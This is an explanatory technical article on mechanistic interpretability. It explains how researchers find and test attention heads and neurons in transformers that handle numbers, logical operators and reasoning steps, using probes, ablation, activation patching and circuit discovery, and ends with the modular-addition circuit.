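# Attention heads and neurons specialised for numbers, logical operators and reasoning steps in transformers

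## Attention heads, neurons and what counts as specialised

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's internal weights, so anyone who wants to know how a model gets from "3 + 5 =" to "8" has to examine the inside of the trained network. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Since about 2022, its researchers have reported that some attention heads and neurons, which are small parts of the model, handle numbers, that others handle logical words such as "not" and "implies", and that others help the model move from one line of written reasoning to the next. These heads and neurons are usually called "specialised".

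### From "3 + 5 =" to "8"

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. Ignoring spaces, "3 + 5 =" becomes four tokens: 3, +, 5 and =. Models differ in how they split longer numbers. The Llama 3 models have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, which is why Naganna, Sijan and Kalita chose them for their study of arithmetic, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

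The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and to tens of thousands in the largest. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer of the model contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each of these takes the stream as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream at position $i$ after $L$ layers is

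$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}\Big),$$

where $x_i^0$ is the starting vector, $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what that layer's MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. A contribution stays there unless a later part cancels it by adding its negative. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can also take one of them out and see what the model loses.

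After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the one for "=", by a matrix that yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "8" to get the highest score, that vector has to point in a direction that favours "8". At first it is just the vector for an equals sign and contains no information about 3 or 5.

Attention heads bring that information over. At every position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the query at "=" with the key at each position up to and including "=". The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

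$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for "3", 0 for "+", 2 for "5" and 0 for "=". The attention weights are then about 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06, so the vector the head adds to the residual stream at "=" comes mostly from the two numbers. Weighting the numbers equally can lose their order. This doesn't matter for 3 + 5, but it would for 3 − 5, unless the value vectors also encode each number's position.

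Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. The queries and keys determine where it attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. A head can therefore put nearly all its attention weight on numbers and still copy something other than their size.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Without its bias terms, it is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{n} \sigma(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n .$$

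Each neuron $n$ has a key vector $k_n$ and a value vector $v_n$, which are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; in the simplest case, ReLU, it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron's key vector might match a stream that contains 3, 5 and addition. On "3 + 5 =", their dot product might be 2.5, so the neuron would add 2.5 times its value vector to the stream. On "3 × 5 =", the dot product might be negative, so the neuron would add nothing. If the value vector points towards "8", the neuron raises the score of the right answer to "3 + 5 =".

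Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave this account in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average, which is evidence against the idea that each neuron has one job. The evidence on value vectors was weaker. In the upper layers, a value vector's top-ranked token matched the actual next word of the neuron's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but it holds for few neurons and was close to absent in the lower layers. Single neurons also didn't usually determine a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least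 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

Many newer models, including Llama 3, compute a neuron's activation as the product of two terms, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the gate and the up term in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When this product is negative, the neuron adds its value vector with the sign reversed. What makes a neuron fire can also differ from what it contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

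The two formulas suggest that heads fetch the numbers and neurons compute with them. The architecture requires heads to do the fetching, because an MLP can only read its own position, so neurons can't add 3 and 5 until heads have brought both to one place. Whether the computing is left to neurons is an empirical question, because $W_O W_V$ can transform what it copies and the softmax is nonlinear. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the split as a tendency, with heads that "primarily" route information and MLPs that "often" transform it. Naganna and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a label from a model's activations, to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. At the final position, the probes first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19, well over halfway through the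 model. This fits the split, since it leaves plenty of earlier layers for heads to deliver the operands, but probe accuracy doesn't show which parts of the model computed the answer.

A model can also represent a number without dedicating a single neuron to it. Researchers call a direction in activation space that represents something a "feature". If $\phi$ is the direction for "this is a number", the dot product $\phi \cdot x$ measures how strongly the residual stream $x$ expresses it. No axis of the residual stream is special, because rotating the whole space and the matrices with it would give the same model. Inside the MLP, the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the single neuron a natural candidate for a meaningful unit. Opinion has shifted more than once on whether it is the right one. Treating features as directions is also an approximation, and Barez and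 colleagues list several exceptions.

### Four claims in one word

Calling a neuron "specialised for numbers" can mean that it responds to numbers, that the model needs it for some task with numbers, that it is sufficient for that task, or that it does little else. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs a different experiment to support it.

Showing that a head or neuron responds to something takes the least work, because it only requires running text through the model and recording the activity. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) defines a head's selectivity as its attention to target positions, divided by what an even spread over the other positions would give. With 101 tokens and one target, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the target scores 0.6 ÷ 0.01, or 60, and the paper labels any head that scores above 30. *Head Pursuit* (2025) instead uses "specialization" to mean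 the share of the variance in a head's output that a given concept accounts for. Both measures describe the head's activity but don't show whether the rest of the model uses it.

Barez and colleagues offer formulas for the other three claims. Let $M$ be the model's score on a task and $S$ the part under study. Ablating a part means replacing its activation with a reference value, such as zero or an average.

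$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Specificity is the effect of ablating $S$ on the task, divided by the sum of its effects on that task and on a set of control tasks.

A hypothetical neuron fires at a strength of 4 on every number and stays near 0 on everything else. Its strongest inputs would all be digits, years and prices, so anybody would call it a number neuron. The model gets 98 of 100 additions right, and 97 with the neuron set to zero, so necessity is about 0.01. With everything except the neuron ablated, the model gets 1 right, so sufficiency is also about 0.01. Setting the neuron to zero also lowers the model's score by 12 points on a test of choosing the right unit after a measurement and by 7 on completing dates, so specificity for addition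 is 1 ÷ (1 + 12 + 7), or 0.05. The neuron has little effect on addition and mainly makes "km", "percent" and the names of months more likely after a number.

In real networks too, a unit can be selective without being important. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews experiments in which the units most selective for one class of input were no more important to the network than the others, and perhaps less. Results for language are mixed, since at least one study found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Removing single units also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that encourages or discourages selectivity. Networks trained to be less selective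 did about as well, and sometimes better. One reason a responsive part may be dispensable is redundancy. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, point out that many heads in a trained model learn much the same thing. A low necessity score is therefore weak evidence that a part is unused, since a duplicate may have compensated for its removal.

An attention head or neuron can be important for predicting text in general without being specialised for a particular task. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) selects 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in the small model Pythia-160M because they have counterparts in another model, GPT-2. Setting these neurons to zero damaged the prediction of ordinary text far more than zeroing equally large sets from the same layers.

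Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether components are specific to a task, using five models and six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic. For each task, they used two automated methods to find the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most. They then compared the accuracy lost by removing a task's own set with the accuracy lost by removing the sets found for other tasks. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 with the other, so most of what these sets contribute to a task is not specific to it. When the sets consisted of single neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. Those present in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the set for a typical example, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for heads and blocks.

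Their two tasks closest to numbers and logic gave different results. On Boolean logic, the same heads and blocks recurred across examples, but removing them hurt performance little more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. On addition, the components that its set did not share with another task's set were both necessary and fairly specific to the task. Removing them eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

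Whether a set of neurons is sufficient for a task depends on what else in the model the experimenter left running. Naganna and colleagues found that a compact set of late neurons recovers nearly all of Llama-3-8B's performance on addition and subtraction when they replaced the activity of the other late neurons with averages. But every attention head and every layer before the sixteenth still worked normally, so the result shows only that these neurons are enough once the rest of the model has prepared their input. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit, a set of connected heads and neurons said to carry out one task, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

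### What it means to track something

"Tracking" is a stronger term than "responding". It implies that the activity of a head or neuron changes when the thing it tracks changes, and stays the same when only the context changes.

A neuron that fires on the token "3" in "3 + 5", "Figure 3" and "3 Main Street" is tracking the symbol rather than the amount. One that tracks the amount should respond the same way to "3", "three" and a list of three apples, and its activation should change in some regular way when the amount goes from three to four. If the model uses the neuron for addition, copying its activation from a run on "4 + 5 =" into a run on "3 + 5 =" should move the answer from 8 towards 9.

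A test for an operator keeps the numbers fixed and changes the sign between them. A component that tracks the operator responds differently to 3 + 5 and 3 × 5, and shows the same difference between 20 + 7 and 20 × 7. Logical operators are harder to test because a logical relation and the word for it do not always occur together. "If it rains, the match is off" expresses an implication without the word "implies", and a head that attends to every "not" may be reacting to a common short word, regardless of which part of the sentence it applies to.

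A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For example, if a model is asked how many pens are left when Ann has 3 boxes of 5 and gives away 4, it might write "3 × 5 = 15" on one line and "15 − 4 = 11" on the next. Every token it writes becomes part of its own input, so on the second line a head can retrieve the 15 from the first, and the model doesn't have to calculate it again. Tracking the model's place in these steps can mean registering which step it is on, that a step has just ended, or which earlier result the current step depends on.

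Each of these can be confused with a more general behaviour. Later steps come later in the text, so a component that tracks only token position will appear to count steps. A component that seems to detect the end of a step may respond to line breaks and full stops wherever they occur. And since 15 occurs twice, a head that attends from the second occurrence to the first may do so for any repeated token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes attention to duplicates among the six standard patterns it screens for. An experimenter can test for these alternatives by varying the length of the steps or by adding another 15 in a sentence irrelevant to the sum.

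The written steps may also omit some of the model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. When a model answers 11 without first writing 15, heads have no written 15 to attend to, and researchers have to look in the activations for any 15 the model computed.

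## How specialised parts are found and tested, 2015 to 2026

Researchers found the first specialised units in language models by inspection. They ran text through a network, recorded how strongly each unit fired and looked for patterns. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this with LSTMs, a kind of network that predates the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a list of numbers, called "cells", as its memory. The researchers trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the next line break, so its value roughly tracked line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on until they closed, even in a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training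 method could not directly learn dependencies longer than 100 characters.

The evidence was a set of passages coloured by how strongly selected cells activated. These passages show that a cell responds to quotations, but not that the network relies on that cell to close them.

Transformers gave researchers attention weights to inspect as well. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a model that fills in missing words and can therefore attend both backwards and forwards. They treated each head as a classifier that links a word to whichever other word it attends to most. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always chose the word at the best fixed distance. This comparison matters because a head can score well without doing much better than the rule. Another head scored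 70.4% on nouns that modify other nouns, where the rule scored 70.2%.

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. An even spread would have put about one sixty-fourth there. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending to a separator was a way of doing nothing. Small changes in the attention to separators made little difference to BERT's output, and the direct-object head attended mostly to the separator when the current word was not a noun. If the separators had instead stored a summary of the passage for other heads to read, heads operating at a separator should have gathered information from the whole passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to separators.

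### Attention sinks

The softmax function makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head needs somewhere to put that weight when no earlier token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the tokens that absorb it "attention sinks". They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024 in memory. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them.

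A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its attention weight and on the length of the vector that the head copies from it. In the notation of the previous section, the size of the contribution is

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert .$$

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on a "5". If the copied vectors have lengths 0.1 and 4, the contributions are 0.08 and 0.8, so the "5" contributes ten times as much with a quarter of the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT and found that separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for other words.

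Modern models also direct much of their attention to sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Its value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the first token, so the head is active after an apostrophe and idle otherwise. Barbero and colleagues argue that training produces sinks because sinks limit how much information tokens exchange over many layers. When they removed the first token from Gemma 7B's input, replacing one word with a near-synonym changed the other tokens' representations much more.

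Attention sinks complicate any claim about heads that attend to the ends of reasoning steps. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) warns that punctuation can act as a local sink, and suggests looking for tokens with a high attention weight and a short value vector. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also uses the lengths of value vectors and head outputs, along with attention weights, to decide which heads are inactive. But *BOS Summary* (2026) points to recent work arguing that sinks carry structured information about the whole input, so a researcher cannot dismiss a head merely because it attends to one.

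In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same behaviour to switch off a head. They let the head attend only to the first token and the current one. In the six open models they examined, those two tokens already received 64 to 80% of the attention from the last token of a prompt.

### Probes and the logit lens

Attention weights leave open what the residual stream contains. A probe can look for a particular quantity there, but a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. They called the real task's accuracy minus the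 control task's accuracy the probe's "selectivity". (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a head or neuron.)

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from before BERT. The control task gave each word a random label, and a probe's selectivity was its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A control for a number probe would give 15 one random label and 16 another. If the probe learns those labels as easily as the numbers' sizes, its accuracy on sizes may only mean that it can tell the tokens apart.

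*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control task measures the probe alone. Judged by a control task, the paper's own method looked the least selective of those compared, which contradicted its other tests. The random labels still depend on the word, so they are easier to learn from a representation that preserves the word's identity. A control also has to match the shortcut the experimenter is worried about, which in chains of thought is often position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early positions, so a probe could have learned only the position. To test for this, the study shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes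 on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes examined did better than their controls, by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Information can sit in the residual stream without the model using it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for use by removing a property from the activations and measuring what the model loses. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) applied the method to addition. It trained a linear probe to read the value of the sum from a middle layer, then deleted the directions that the probe relied on. This lowered accuracy, while deleting as much along random directions left it at 100%. The study took this as evidence that the model needs the information. However, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that with an older deletion method, random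 deletions hurt the model more than the targeted one in two cases out of three. Two newer and more precise methods did not have this problem.

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no labels. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses only after the last layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U .$$

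The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. On "3 + 5 =", a researcher can see at which layer "8" first reaches the top. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that it fails on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others, by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model measured and one 75 times its size differed by less than 0.01 bits.

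One cause is that layers can represent the same thing in different directions. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$, and applied the lens to $A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell$. They trained this "tuned lens" to reproduce the model's final prediction rather than the right answer, which makes it less likely to learn information the model lacks. They also found that deleting the directions most important to the lens tended to have an outsized effect on the model. This check is important because a lens by itself can't show whether the model uses the information it decodes. A lens can also miss information. If "8" first appears at layer 20, the sum may have been available earlier in a form the lens could not decode.

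### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a model uses a head or neuron, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes. The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero. But later layers may depend on a component's usual output even when that output carries no information about the task. If a neuron's activation is always about 4, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input it never received in training. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts.

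The reference prompts determine what mean ablation removes. Replacing a head's output with its average over many addition prompts removes information about the specific numbers but keeps the information that the task is addition. Averaging over sums, products and quotients also removes much of the information about the operator. The average may be a value that the component never takes on any real prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this objection to replacing activations with either zeros or averages, and instead uses activations from a different input.

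To study arithmetic with activation patching, a researcher might run the model on a clean prompt such as "3 + 5 =" and save its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt such as "3 + 4 =", replaces one head's output at "=" with the output saved from the clean run, and runs the later layers as usual. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used the underlying idea to study gender bias, treating individual neurons as intermediate steps between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the pronoun the model predicts next.

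Suppose the probability of "8" is 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one, and that the patch raises it from 0.1 to 0.45. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1} = 0.5 .$$

So this one head's output is enough to restore half of the difference, but the head doesn't necessarily do half of the addition. Both prompts contain a 3, a plus sign and an equals sign. A head that only reads the plus sign has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. To find that head, the researcher has to compare "3 + 5 =" with "3 × 5 =". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can reveal only the parts of the model that process the difference between the two prompts.

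The direction of the copy also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Denoising a late component can restore the behaviour even if earlier components did the computation, because the late activations already include their results. For example, patching the entire residual stream at "=" after the last layer restores the answer completely but does not show where the model added the numbers.

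A patched head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these effects by sending the new activation only to a chosen target. Wang and colleagues developed it on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". They first replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing other names, but only along the paths that lead to the model's output without passing through another head. Three heads near the end of the model strongly raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John". Next they patched the paths into those heads' queries and found four earlier heads that reduce their attention to "John". Working backwards like this led them to a circuit of 26 heads.

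They then tested whether the three late heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through each head's value and output matrices, and checked whether the same name was among the five top-ranked tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence for the label "name mover", because the test is separate from the patching that found the heads.

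Patching one component at a time is slow, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $m$ is the quantity of interest and $a$ the activation of a neuron, then

$$\Delta m \approx \left(a^{\text{corrupt}} - a^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken on the clean run. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it extends a straight line from the clean value. Suppose $m$ stays at 0 while $a$ is negative and equals $a$ once it is positive. If $a$ goes from −1 to 3, $m$ really rises by 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

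Naganna and colleagues therefore used both methods to find arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B. They selected 2,000 candidates per layer by attribution patching, reranked them by exact patching and kept the best 200. Their measure of a neuron's effect amounts to

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the correct answer, $r'$ is the corrupted prompt's answer, and $P$ and $P^*$ are probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises "7" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers "8" from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is (2 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.5. The divisions make the measure sensitive to small probabilities. A rise in "7" from 0.001 to 0.011 would add more to the score than the rise from 0.1 to 0.3, though the model would still almost never answer 7.

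### Circuits and features

Once researchers have a list of important parts, they need to know whether the list is long enough. The usual measure, faithfulness, is the sufficiency score from the previous section with a baseline subtracted from both of its terms:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}} .$$

Here $m_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's score, $m_{\text{ablated}}$ the score with everything ablated, and $m_{\text{circuit}}$ the score with only the circuit left. With scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.84, faithfulness is (0.84 − 0.2) ÷ (1.0 − 0.2), or 0.8. Subtracting the ablated score excludes what the model would score without the circuit. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablation removes parts that work against the right answer, such as two attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

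A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses or include parts that it doesn't, so Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness and minimality. A complete circuit should respond like the full model when the same parts are knocked out of both, and a minimal circuit contains nothing irrelevant to the task. Their circuit met these criteria better than a simpler one did, but it failed the hardest tests.

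*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automated the search for circuits. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output, patches each incoming connection, drops those with little effect and repeats the procedure one step further back. Later methods score connections with gradients, as in attribution patching, or learn a mask that selects which connections to keep.

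Other researchers have changed the unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, f_i .$$

Each $f_i$ is a candidate feature, and most of the coefficients $\alpha_i(x)$ are zero. Zhou and colleagues note that an MLP in a modern language model usually has more than 10,000 neurons, while an autoencoder can reduce the active units to examine to fewer than 100. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use similar features to describe a whole computation. The nodes are the features active on one prompt, and each connection is weighted by how much one feature contributes to another. Both methods work on an approximation of the model, so their explanations omit whatever the learned features fail to reconstruct. Because each graph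 covers a single prompt, a graph for "3 + 5 =" may not apply to "30 + 50 =".

### Backup heads and interchangeable parts

Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that start moving the name to the output when the name movers are ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the "hydra effect" in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda report that, in McGrath and colleagues' result, the backup restored about 70% of what the missing part had contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 0.6.

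When one head is changed, other heads can compensate. Researchers can partly solve this problem by patching only the direct path from the head to the output, so that the other heads keep their original activations. They can also ablate a head together with its suspected backups.

Redundancy can also hide a part from a search. Suppose two heads both copy the 5 to the final position, and either copy is enough for the model to answer 8. Corrupting either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a search that tests heads one at a time misses both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the next component needs both inputs, and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. These names describe how parts of the network combine, not whether the prompt contains the words "and" or "or".

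| How two heads combine | Corrupting one head in a clean run | Restoring one head in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both are needed | The answer fails, which reveals the head | Nothing changes, so the head goes unnoticed |
| OR: either is enough | Nothing changes, so the head goes unnoticed | The answer returns, which reveals the head |
| ADDER: each adds a share | The answer weakens, which reveals the head | The answer partly returns, which reveals the head |

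Most circuit-finding methods only corrupt clean runs, so they miss OR gates or find only part of them. Chen and colleagues also searched by restoring corrupted runs, then compared the results. They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoring revealed it, an AND gate if only corrupting did, and an ADDER gate if both did. They checked these classes on Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, while removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. The OR gates also mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected of duplicates.

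Chen and colleagues' combined search found circuits whose removal hurt task performance more, which means the search missed less. But they report that these circuits were no more faithful than those found by corrupting alone. The sorting also depends on the two searches returning about the same number of connections. If one returns many more, ordinary ADDER connections are misclassified.

OR gates are one reason several circuits can explain the same behaviour. A faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so a model with ten independent OR gates of two inputs each would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small and equally faithful circuits. The one a researcher publishes may depend on chance. In ACDC, it depends on the order of the search, because once the algorithm has discarded one of a gate's two inputs, the other becomes indispensable and stays. In EdgePruning, which learns a mask,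 it depends on the mask's random starting values.

Chen and colleagues measured this by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the connections on which each pair disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the task with the names, pairs of ordinary EdgePruning circuits disagreed on about 90 more connections, on average, than pairs from the two-way search. The difference was about 22 for ACDC and about 5 for EAP, which uses gradients. EAP's consistency does not show that its circuits are good, because it misses OR gates entirely when it only corrupts clean runs. A claim that a head belongs to "the" circuit for a task is therefore stronger if the head appears repeatedly across seeds and methods.

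Finally, damage from an ablation means little without a comparison, since removing almost anything from a network may do some harm. The usual control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads or neurons, preferably from the same layers. Patching also needs controls. Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of arithmetic neurons from a problem that the model had solved into one that it had failed. As controls, they patched random neurons, to see whether any disturbance of that size would help, and copied the arithmetic neurons' activations from a problem with different numbers. If the second control had corrected the answers just as often, the neurons might only have triggered arithmetic in general, without supplying information about the particular sum.

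## The first number circuits, in small models, from 2022

Researchers first explained in detail how a transformer computes with numbers by studying modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number $p$ and keeping the remainder. On a clock, where $p = 12$, 10 + 3 gives 1. There are only $p^2$ possible sums, so a researcher can run a small network on all of them and inspect every weight. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to get new ones right, a pattern called "grokking". By that point the network presumably had a method for adding, which researchers then tried to find.

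Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had fully reverse-engineered a number circuit in a small model. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, called the algorithm "completely understandable". Researchers hoped that an algorithm found in a tiny model would also help to explain a large one, because the universality hypothesis holds that networks of different sizes and designs tend to arrive at the same solutions.

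### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, on 30% of the possible sums. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign.

The model first turns each number into sines and cosines. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to $a$ moves the point $k/p$ of the way round the circle.

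Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The next step multiplies their sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of the sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

This adds the two angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the model gets the remainder without having to divide. Finally, the output weights compare the result with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every candidate answer $c$:

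$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

The values $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed weights, so this step does not need to multiply inputs again. The score of $c$ is a weighted sum of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ over several frequencies. When $p$ is prime, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

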